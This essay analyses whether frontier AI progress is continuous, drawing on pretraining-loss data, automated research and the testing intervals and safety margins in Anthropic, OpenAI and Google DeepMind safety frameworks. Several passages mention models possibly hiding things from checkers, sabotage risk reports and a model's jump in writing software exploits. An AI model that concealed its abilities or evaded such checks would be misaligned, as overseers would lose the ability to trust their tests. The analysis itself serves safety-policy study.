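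Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts had searched for historical exceptions and found several events that each matched more than a century of earlier progress on at least one measure. But they had searched so widely that they still judged the base rate to be fairly low. This is good evidence that jumps are unusual, but it gives less support for releasing a model, since even a 13% chance of a jump was enough to justify holding back in the earlier worked example.

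The second kind of evidence comes from broad benchmarks, which combine scores on many tasks. Owen (2024) found that researchers could predict a model's score from smaller models with an error of up to 20 percentage points when training computation grew tenfold. At the fourfold annual growth that Shah and colleagues cite, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months, so a model forecast to score 60% after that time could score anywhere from 40% to 80%. Gadre and colleagues (2024) did much better, predicting the average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point from models trained with a twentieth of the computation. Ruan and colleagues (2024) found that a single factor, something like general competence, rose smoothly as computation grew 100,000-fold.

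Performance on individual tasks is less predictable. Researchers call an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Shah and colleagues searched the literature for leaps from chance to above 90% and found only a few. GPT-3 made one on a set of mathematical word problems, and GPT-4 made one on a test whose designers had looked for tasks that are difficult for language models. In both cases training computation had grown roughly tenfold or more, so a model of intermediate size might have revealed the change earlier.

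Some apparent leaps come from the way researchers score tests. Suppose an answer has ten tokens (words or pieces of words) and counts as correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right half the time will get 0.1% of the answers right. At 80% per token it gets 11%, and at 95% it gets 60%. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) found that many leaps became smooth curves when they gave partial credit.

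Shah and colleagues were not fully reassured by this, because people often care about all-or-nothing results. A ten-step break-in fails if any step fails, so a smooth rise in the reliability of each step can take an attacker from almost certain failure to frequent success. A developer can see this coming only if it measures the individual steps.

Capabilities can also jump after a release. Users sometimes find ways to get more out of an existing model, such as prompting it differently or building software around it. If one of these methods greatly improved a model that was already public, many people would suddenly have access to capabilities that had never been tested for safety. Shah and colleagues call this "potentially destabilizing". This is awkward for their plan because a smooth relationship between training inputs and capability does not protect against it.

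Finally, Shah and colleagues argue that specific proposals for how a jump might occur are weak. The one they find most compelling is a threshold, such as a level of coherent reasoning that makes many abilities possible at once. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, has a similar threshold. It helps only models above a certain size, but its benefits grow smoothly from there. They expect future thresholds to matter little because jumps are rare in other fields that have thresholds. This relies on the historical argument again, so it adds less new evidence than it appears to.

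### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026, OpenAI published data that allow a partial test of the assumption. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the intelligence of modern AI comes mainly from training a model to predict a very large body of data. He released the company's record of how well its models predict data after pretraining, the first stage of training.

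The measure is called pretraining loss or log-perplexity. Researchers calculate it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). A lower loss means better prediction. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026), which correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 40% for the correct token. A model with a loss of about 0.76, which corresponds to 47%, began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

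In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for OpenAI's models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. A reduction that took four years at the old rate would take less than seven months at the new one.

Ordinary scaling would have produced the opposite pattern. Shah and colleagues cite research in which loss follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in computation reduces loss by less than the previous one. If inputs had grown steadily, the decline in loss should have slowed.

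The break may be partly an artefact of measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI had changed how it divides text into tokens and might not have corrected for this. OpenAI acknowledged that it has limited test data, which come from its own code. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact, but Mowshowitz doubted it.

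Even if the break is real, it is a break in loss, while Google DeepMind's assumption is about general capability. Kaplan (2026) pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. That stage can have a large effect. Lorica (2026) noted in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

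Broad measures of capability didn't show the same break in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model could then predict single tokens much better without an equal gain on long tasks.

An earlier break appears in an index that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Epoch AI found that the best score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. In a separate analysis, it found that models trained to reason at length showed a one-off jump, followed by progress two to three times as fast as that of other models. This is the most direct challenge to the condition that jumps should not be too general. But Epoch AI plotted progress against time, and companies were also putting more effort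 into reinforcement learning, so the jump may have been smaller relative to inputs.

### Whether the inputs grew enough

Testing continuity would require plotting loss or capability against inputs. OpenAI plotted loss against dates, and Raschka wrote that he would love to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis.

Suppose, as a rough approximation, that loss falls by the same amount each time effective compute doubles. For loss to fall 7.1 times as fast, effective compute would have to double 7.1 times as often. If effective compute in OpenAI's pretraining had been growing 1.5-fold a year before the break, it would have to grow about 18-fold a year afterwards, or about 19,000-fold if it had been growing fourfold. Both figures would be higher under the power law. Continuity is therefore much easier to defend if OpenAI's pretraining had barely advanced before 2026.

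gw (2026) proposed this in *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous thread on LessWrong. gw wrote that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied the research it had accumulated, and then used computing power that had been available for some time. The record fits this account fairly well. Mowshowitz noted that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

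If gw is right, loss may have stayed on trend relative to everything OpenAI had put into research, while the models improved abruptly. This would be an overhang of unused discoveries as well as unused chips. A company can know about its own overhang and prepare, whereas people outside see only the sudden improvement. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warned that a deliberate cap on loss could create the same problem, because companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them.

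AI may also have done some of the extra research. The Chinese outlet 虎嗅网 (2026) reports in *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* that OpenAI said its coding agent Codex had contributed to insights about pretraining. The share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. Most of that rise came after the break in February, so it better explains why loss kept falling than why it started to fall.

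AI progress can also come from sources other than larger training runs. 机器之心 (2026), in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, reported a statement by Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations per training run, and often far fewer. Better data can account for much of the progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and data collections of different years. They found that between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient.

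The assumption counts data as an input, so Patel and Han's result is consistent with continuity. But it is hard to say how much extra data a better selection of text is equivalent to. If researchers infer this from how much the model improved, the input will always appear to have grown enough to explain the improvement.

OpenAI's record neither refutes approximate continuity nor gives it much support. The break could have occurred because OpenAI used many stored-up inputs at once, because there was a jump in what those inputs achieved, or both. OpenAI has not published enough to show which.

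### Automated research as an input

The same difficulty affects the most important part of Google DeepMind's argument. Shah and colleagues expect that AI able to do expert-level machine-learning research could cause a large jump in capabilities over a short calendar time. They say continuity would still hold because the jump would come from a surge in research effort, which is one of the inputs.

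They illustrate the acceleration with a model from growth economics, in which the efficiency of AI software, *A*, grows at a rate proportional to *A*^(−β) × *I*^λ, where *I* is research effort. A larger β means that new ideas become harder to find more quickly, and a larger λ means extra effort raises the growth rate more. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, research effort is proportional to *A* itself, so the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves.

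If λ is 1, β is 0.5, and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year, each later doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before. The tenth takes about 16 days, and efficiency grows a thousandfold in about 40 months without any jump relative to research effort.

Nobody knows whether λ is greater than β. Erdil and colleagues (2024) estimated λ/β at 0.83 for computer chess, where the data are best, which would mean progress doesn't keep accelerating. Their median estimate for other kinds of software was above 1, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The model also omits experiments, which would slow progress, and new chips, which would speed it up.

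Counting automated research as an input is reasonable. If a company hires ten times as many researchers and makes several times as much progress, nobody would call the result a discontinuity. But the research effort of a million AI agents is harder to measure than the number of human researchers, because it depends on how good the agents' work is. If a company estimates that effort from how much progress has sped up, effort and progress will match by construction, and no acceleration could count as evidence against continuity.

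Shah and colleagues say in a footnote that a sufficiently drastic acceleration relative to inputs would count as a jump, so their assumption could be refuted. To make this a usable test, a company would have to decide in advance how to count research done by AI. It could measure how many hours of expert work an agent replaces on a fixed set of research tasks, use the result to forecast the next model's capabilities, and publish the forecast before training the model. A large forecast error would then be evidence of a jump.

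Measuring progress in algorithms raises a similar problem, because some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a new design makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. A company that measured the gain on the small run would be surprised by the gain on the large one. Davidson thinks companies probably measure often enough to keep this error small, and wants them to publish the data that would show whether an intelligence explosion is likely.

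Rapid progress in one company's models can also have more than one explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a long-running LessWrong thread, nostalgebraist (2024) responded to METR's report on Anthropic by noting that OpenAI and Anthropic had each sped up about twofold, but at different times. OpenAI's speedup came in 2024, when agents were too weak to help much with research. Anthropic's speedup in late 2025 might then be the same gain from reinforcement learning, arriving later. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) fitted Anthropic's results with a jump when it introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. If a company credits automated research with gains that came from a new training method, it will overestimate how much automated research contributes and could overlook a real jump.

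### Time for people to react

Shah and colleagues accept that, even without jumps, a period of acceleration could leave "very little calendar time" to notice problems and make good decisions. They propose having AI do more of the safety work as well. They argue that what looks like a jump in calendar time would look closer to the trend when measured against the amount of thinking that went into preparing for it.

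This works only for preparation that AI can speed up. Suppose that, to prepare for each new model, a company spends nine months on analysis and engineering, and people then take one month to check the results and decide what to do. If AI makes the analysis and engineering a hundred times as fast, preparation still takes a little over a month. That is quick enough if a new model arrives every six months, but not every three weeks.

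The AI systems also have to do the safety work well. Progress in capabilities is relatively easy to check, because a new training method either improves a model's scores or doesn't. It is harder to tell whether a model is hiding something, especially if the system checking it might be hiding something too. Shah and colleagues want tools that help people verify AI-written safety research efficiently. They expect AI to eventually do the vast majority of the thinking in AI safety, and they describe the transition as a period of elevated risk.

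Google DeepMind's plan also assumes that someone can foresee which abilities will come next. Yudkowsky objected, in a comment that Mowshowitz quoted, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but a safety team can't tell from such a forecast which abilities to build defences against. Google DeepMind tests its models at intervals partly to find out which abilities those are.

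## How safety frameworks measure the step from one model to the next

A company relies on Google DeepMind's assumption of approximate continuity when it decides how often to test its models for dangerous abilities. If it tests every six months, it is assuming that no ability will go from harmless to dangerous between tests. AI companies publish their rules for testing in their safety frameworks. A typical framework lists capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and describes the safeguards the company intends to have ready before a model reaches each one.

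To have safeguards ready before its models reach a capability threshold, a company has to respond while they are still some way below it. This distance, called the safety margin, has to cover everything models could gain before the next round of tests and while engineers install the safeguards. Choosing a testing interval or a safety margin therefore requires some estimate of how much capabilities can increase from one model to the next.

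### Intervals and margins in effective compute

Early frameworks measured the step partly in effective compute. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a company uses three times as much computing power as a year earlier and its algorithms have become three times as efficient, so its effective compute has grown ninefold.

A testing interval measured in effective compute adjusts to the speed of progress. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it quadruples in about seven and a half months. If progress becomes twice as fast, effective compute grows 81-fold a year and quadruples in less than four months. A company that tests after every fourfold rise will then test twice as often, without anyone rewriting the rules. If it tests every six months instead, effective compute will grow ninefold between tests, up from threefold before the speedup.

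The safety margin has to be larger than the interval between tests. Suppose a company tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute and keeps a sixfold margin, and a model only just passes. By the next test, effective compute may have quadrupled, which leaves a factor of 1.5 before the threshold. The company then has about two months to install its safeguards if effective compute grows ninefold a year, or about one month if it grows 81-fold.

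This calculation assumes that testers can recognise a model that is a factor of six below the threshold. They can do so only if the ability rises smoothly enough with effective compute that weaker models show some sign of it. If the ability appears abruptly at a certain scale, a model just short of that scale may score no better than a much weaker one, and testers would then get no warning despite the margin.

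### The fourfold, twofold and sixfold figures

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even during a training run. It also required them every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an essay critical of a later version, quotes the rule. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled.

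Anthropic's policy used the sixfold figure as its safety margin, while Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 used it as a testing interval. Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold rise and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

Only Anthropic's fourfold trigger survived the first revision of its framework, and the company dropped that in 2026.

| Framework | When the company planned to assess its models | Safety margin |
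|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | After every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | Sixfold |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | After a fourfold rise, or six months of improvements made after the main training run | No number |
| Anthropic, February to July 2026 | A report on risks every three to six months, with extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model | No number |
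| OpenAI, December 2023 | As often as needed, including after a rise of more than twofold or a major algorithmic breakthrough | No number, but forecasts could trigger safeguards |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Before any deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a new threshold | No number |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | After every sixfold rise, and every three months of fine-tuning progress | No number |
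| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Regularly, and when a model might be exceptionally more capable than earlier ones | No number |

Anthropic explained its changes in the most detail. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six because the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often rather than test thoroughly or improve their methods. It dropped the sixfold margin because the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large a margin should be.

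According to a review that Anthropic published at the same time, the latest tests had finished three days late, and some had left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason before answering. In one area, the company had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin. It could not predict such margins confidently, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. Anthropic thought this posed minimal risk "at present, where capability improvements happen more smoothly with scale", but added that numerical predictions might become necessary later.

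Anthropic accepted a missing margin because it believed progress was smooth. That belief was not quite sufficient by itself, because smooth progress makes a margin possible to estimate, but a company that has not estimated it doesn't know how close its models are to the threshold. A member of Anthropic's staff gave a better reason in the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. The tests had significantly understated what the models could do, but the models were so far below the thresholds that better tests would probably not have changed the conclusion. That reason holds only while models are far below the thresholds. Imprecise tests matter most when models are close to a threshold, which is also when a company most needs the margin.

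By August 2026 Anthropic was more cautious about treating progress as smooth. In the part of its *Risk Report* (2026) about misaligned models, it listed the possibility that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale" as a limitation of its analysis.

Anthropic dropped the fourfold trigger when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The company said AI was developing too rapidly to specify in advance which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold. It now asks for a strong argument that a model is safe, but doesn't specify what evidence the argument should use. This avoids tying safety to a test that models outgrow. However, a company can adjust an argument to fit a convenient conclusion more easily than it can adjust a number, and outsiders can't easily tell when the argument is late. Anthropic still listed the July 2026 version of the policy as current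 on 2 December.

Rules with numbers can still leave room for interpretation. In the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic promised to check "routinely" whether six months had passed or effective compute had quadrupled, and to run thorough tests if so. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objected that this was weaker than a promise to test at least every six months. The Anthropic employee who replied was puzzled by the distinction, but the wording allows a company to delay its tests by delaying the check.

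### OpenAI's forecasts and Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

OpenAI's 2023 framework used forecasts, rather than a margin measured in effective compute, to trigger early action. If the company forecast that a model would reach "high" risk in some area, it had to prepare as if the model would get there. In one of the framework's hypothetical scenarios, staff discover a much better way of prompting models, and new estimates suggest that a model still in training will reach "critical" risk in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI then stops developing that model until it has sufficient safeguards.

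A forecast like this can give more warning than a fixed margin because it accounts for the current speed of progress. But it fails more completely if progress jumps, since the company may have prepared nothing for a risk it didn't foresee.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the twofold trigger with a rule based on deployment. By then the company could run automated tests on each model before release, which made a separate trigger less important. But a trigger tied to training also covers models that a company never releases, which its staff may use heavily for months. The 2025 framework covers agents used only inside OpenAI if they represent a substantial increase in capability, so someone must again judge how large the step is.

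The 2025 version also removed the "low" and "medium" risk levels. OpenAI was willing to release medium-risk models anyway, but *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, an essay on the change, argues that the lower levels had still been useful because they placed models on a scale. A company that records a model's rise from low to medium learns something about how soon the next might reach high. If it records only that both models were below high, it can't tell whether a later model reached high after two small steps or one large one.

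OpenAI still allows for error, though without a fixed margin. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal obligations, treats a single round of test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. OpenAI has sometimes assumed, without direct evidence, that a model had crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but found this increasingly hard to establish with confidence. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which its rules required only for a model that had crossed the threshold.

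Being cautious when in doubt about a model's safety protects against weak tests, but not against a jump in capabilities after a test. In that case the company has no doubt, because the model really was harmless when it was tested.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework dealt with this gap more directly. The company planned to set an "alert threshold" on each test to show when a model might reach a dangerous capability before the next round of testing. If progress became too fast for its safety buffer, the company could test more often or lower the threshold. This is the right adjustment, but the framework left the company to decide when progress was too fast. A third version, in September 2025, extended the company's safety reviews to some models used internally on a large scale.

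### A threshold for the speed of progress

Anthropic's current policy retains effective compute to explain a threshold for the speed of progress, which is one of the company's two tests for whether AI has automated AI research. Anthropic considers the threshold met if it observes or expects progress at least twice as fast as the best sustained rate it achieved before AI contributed much to research. The speedup must also plausibly come from automation and look likely to lead to even greater acceleration. In the example where effective compute grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate of progress means 81-fold growth in a year. Doubling researchers' productivity might not meet the threshold, because it might speed up progress by much less.

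The rule therefore depends partly on the shape of takeoff. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that it would not count the threshold as met if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. The company wanted to detect the start of recursive self-improvement, and steady progress doesn't suggest that it has begun. But models that improve steadily can still become dangerous, so the company also needs thresholds for particular abilities.

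The comparison is difficult because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. The company judged in August 2026 that it had not reached the threshold, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed it.

### Six months at two speeds

A fixed testing schedule, like a fixed release schedule, allows larger steps between models as progress speeds up. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, as it did historically, a company that tests every six months would see it grow about 1.8 times between tests. With the doubling time of 3.6 months that METR reported in November 2026, it would grow about 3.2 times. If a model had a ten-hour horizon at one test, its successor at the next test would have an 18-hour horizon at the slower rate and a 32-hour horizon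 at the faster rate.

To keep the step at 1.8 times, Anthropic would have to test about every three months, the interval it abandoned in 2024. Its current range of three to six months allows it to report that often but doesn't require it to.

More frequent testing does not shorten the time needed to install safeguards. If the time horizon doubles every *d* months, tests take place every *t* months and safeguards take *s* months to install, the margin must be at least 2^((*t*+*s*)/*d*). The table assumes that safeguards take three months to install.

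| Doubling time | Interval between tests | Growth between tests | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.4 times |
| 3.6 months | 6 months | 3.2 times | 5.7 times |
| 3.6 months | About 3 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |

Halving the interval between tests restores the old step, but the company still needs a larger margin than before. To return to a margin of 2.4, it would also have to install safeguards in about a month and a half. Engineers may manage that for a filter that blocks dangerous requests, but protecting model weights against theft by a government takes much longer.

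These figures also assume smooth growth. To guard against a sudden threefold improvement on top of the trend, the company has to multiply the margin by three. The second row's margin would then be 17 times, and most useful models would fall inside it. A company that insists on protection against large jumps may hardly be able to release anything, as Google DeepMind's researchers warned in general terms. The size of the jump a company guards against is therefore one of the most consequential choices in a safety framework, but readers can't tell what the company chose if the framework gives no numerical margin.

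Testing more often also has drawbacks. Anthropic complained in 2024 that rushing tests made them worse, and a poor test every three months could miss an ability that a careful one every six months would catch. A company can reduce this problem by running quick automated tests on every version of a model and saving slower ones, such as trials with human experts, for versions that show unexpected gains. This works if the quick tests can detect changes in the abilities that matter.

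Publication adds a further delay. Anthropic's reports can be up to 30 days out of date when they appear, and the report of 14 August 2026 covered models as of 15 July. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, remarked that such a gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long. With six months between reports, a reader may be relying on information seven months old. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon grows almost fourfold in that period. However, Anthropic promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, it allows itself 30 days to provide the analysis.

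### Gains that training compute does not capture

A trigger based only on training compute misses improvements from methods that use little compute, such as fine-tuning, software tools and better prompts. To account for these in their first frameworks, Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined their compute triggers with a three-month limit, and OpenAI added major algorithmic breakthroughs to its twofold rule.

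Companies can try to include later training stages in effective compute by estimating how much extra pretraining would have produced the same improvement. But the estimate depends on which ability they measure. Training a model to solve mathematical problems might improve its mathematics as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would, without improving its biology. A single figure for effective compute would then understate the step in mathematics and overstate it in biology.

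Measuring abilities directly avoids this problem, but different direct measures can still give different sizes for the same step. Anthropic's August 2026 report compared three of its models, developed in the order Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Model 2. *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (吕, 2026) gives results from an internal test of 449 real research and development problems. Mythos Preview solved 54.8% of them, Mythos 5 solved 50.3%, and Model 2 solved 62.8%. On a broader index of capability, however, Mythos 5 improved on Mythos Preview by more than Model 2 improved on Mythos 5. Model 2's gain was only about 1.5 points, with a wide margin of error.

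Anthropic's staff judged that Model 2 was noticeably better for many internal tasks but a smaller leap than Mythos Preview had been. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) notes that Mythos Preview was the first model able to find large numbers of severe software vulnerabilities automatically. Such a jump in one ability matters for safety even if the average across many abilities barely changes.

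Anthropic also estimated that a system able to replace its technical staff would score at least 85% on the internal test. Model 2 scored about 22 percentage points below that, after a gain of 12.5 points over Mythos 5. Two more steps of that size would pass 85%. The comparison is crude because the remaining problems may be harder, but a margin of fewer than two steps leaves little room for a larger-than-expected step.

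Anthropic also acknowledged that models had become too good for its most concrete tests to measure further improvement. When every new model scores close to the maximum, the tests show a small step even if the real one is large.

### Releases that add little to what is available

A company can assess a model's marginal risk, which is how much danger its release would add, rather than how dangerous the model is overall. If people can already get the same help from another model, withholding this one may protect nobody. This argument appeals to a company whose rivals are close behind or ahead, and all three companies' frameworks allow for it to some extent.

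In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision that allows it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the risks in the world have changed. It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune reported that the provision drew criticism.

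The requirement to tell the public is useful because a company can't lower its standards quietly. The other requirements depend on OpenAI's own judgement of its rival, of the overall risk and of what counts as a meaningful increase. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) examined which actions the framework as a whole demands, encourages, allows or refuses, and concluded that it guarantees no risk-reducing practice.

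Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Until 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to reducing the risks from its own models to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did. The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

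GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that, on balance, it is better to be honest about such constraints than to retain commitments a company would not follow. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

When marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic requires both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, to approve the report. The report must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain what Anthropic did to encourage regulation. The company also promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total risk.

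These commitments depend on whether progress is "gradual" in the sense that many developers are at similar levels. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it promises to delay development and release until it can make a strong case for safety. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Whether it waits therefore depends on its estimate of that lead, which it has to make without seeing its rivals' unreleased models.

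OpenAI used marginal reasoning when it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. According to the model card, a document that describes a model and its test results, OpenAI first fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible and found that it stayed below the "high" threshold. OpenAI then considered whether the release would significantly advance what openly available models could do in biology, and concluded that it would not because existing open models came close to the fine-tuned version on most tests.

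The argument was strong in this case because no one can withdraw the open models that OpenAI used for comparison. It is weaker when a rival's model runs only on the rival's own computers, because the rival or a government could still withdraw it after an accident. Withdrawal is less effective, however, once a second company has released an equivalent model. Anthropic's definition of marginal risk covers risks "unavoidably posed" by other systems, but if two companies each treat the other's model as unavoidable, both can justify a release that either might have held back if they had agreed to wait.

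### How small steps add up

Marginal reasoning can permit a large increase in danger through a series of steps that each look harmless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice who tries to build a certain weapon with the tools of 2023 has a 0.1% chance of success. Companies allow a release if it raises this chance by no more than a quarter over the best model already available. The first release raises it to 0.125%, which becomes the baseline for the next company's model. After ten such releases the chance is about 0.9%, and after twenty it is almost 9%. Every company has followed the rule without having to decide whether the total increase, about 87-fold, was acceptable.

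If two companies take turns releasing models and a new one appears every two months, ten releases take 20 months. Progress can be smooth throughout, and the smoother it is, the easier it is to show that each release adds little. Gradual progress therefore strengthens the case for each release without making the combined change any safer.

The same can happen to safeguards. Suppose a company blocks 99% of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 90%. The company lowers its own figure to 95%, still above the rival's. Five times as many dangerous requests now get through, though the company may argue that most of those users could have gone to the rival. If the rival later falls to 80%, the company can go to 85% on the same grounds.

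A fixed baseline prevents this kind of drift. In the first example, a rule that no model may raise the chance above five times its 2023 level would stop the eighth release, however small the increase from the seventh. Both OpenAI and Anthropic use fixed baselines for some biological and chemical risks. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons depends on whether a model could replace a scarce specialist whom a team would otherwise need. As an example of the baseline, Anthropic gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

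Companies have a reasonable defence for not relying on fixed baselines alone. Suppose an open model that anyone can download already raises the novice's chance to 0.6%. A company wants to release a model that would raise it to only 0.55%, runs on the company's own computers and refuses most dangerous requests. The fivefold rule forbids the release, even though the novice could still use the more dangerous open model. Withholding the new model might even do harm if ordinary users turned to the open one instead. As available tools improve, a fixed baseline would eventually forbid almost every new model, including many that could not make anyone more dangerous.

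Old baselines also become harder to use. Researchers can ask volunteers to attempt a task without AI, but they can't easily reconstruct what a determined team would have achieved with the tools of 2021 or 2023. Scientific publications, laboratory services and people's knowledge have changed since then, partly because of AI.

However, in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks, a fixed baseline mainly helps determine which safeguards a model needs, rather than whether the company may release it. A weaker model with good safeguards could pass, and an outdated baseline would lead to some unnecessary precautions. A company can also publish both absolute and marginal risk, and Mowshowitz praised Anthropic's August 2026 report for doing so. Regular figures for both would let readers see how much a series of small increases had added up to, provided the company kept the absolute measure the same in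 each report.

Marginal reasoning has a different weakness if one company makes a sudden jump. That company could not claim that its model added little, so by this reasoning it should hold the model back. If it released the model anyway, every competitor that caught up could cite that release and claim that its own version made almost no difference. The argument would restrain only the first company, and after that company's release it would help the dangerous ability spread.

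## Strategies justified by the expectation of a sudden jump

In April 2026 Anthropic chose to restrict a model that was well ahead of its rivals' models in one dangerous ability. Other people who expect abrupt progress have reached different conclusions. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, planned to build superintelligence without selling anything first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wanted the United States to build it before China, while the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wants the two countries to slow down together. Since people who expect a jump disagree about whether to race or slow down, that expectation alone can't determine which strategy they choose.

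These strategists mean different things by a jump. Anthropic had measured a large step in one ability of a finished model. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo forecast an intelligence explosion driven by automated research, in which progress could increase smoothly with its inputs yet last only about a year.

### Restricting Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Apple, Google, Microsoft and eight other organisations would use it to find and repair flaws in important software, as would more than 40 groups that maintain such software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use.

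The company believed that Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It expected these abilities to spread soon, perhaps to developers who would be less careful, and wanted to give defenders a head start. It hoped to release models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try those safeguards on a less dangerous model first.

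The clearest evidence of a large step came from tests of exploits, which are working methods of attacking a flaw. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a repeat of an experiment on flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Engineers with no security training asked it to find a way into a system overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. Anthropic hadn't trained the model specifically for these tasks, and a month earlier it had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) called this "step-change" one of the main reasons for the restricted release.

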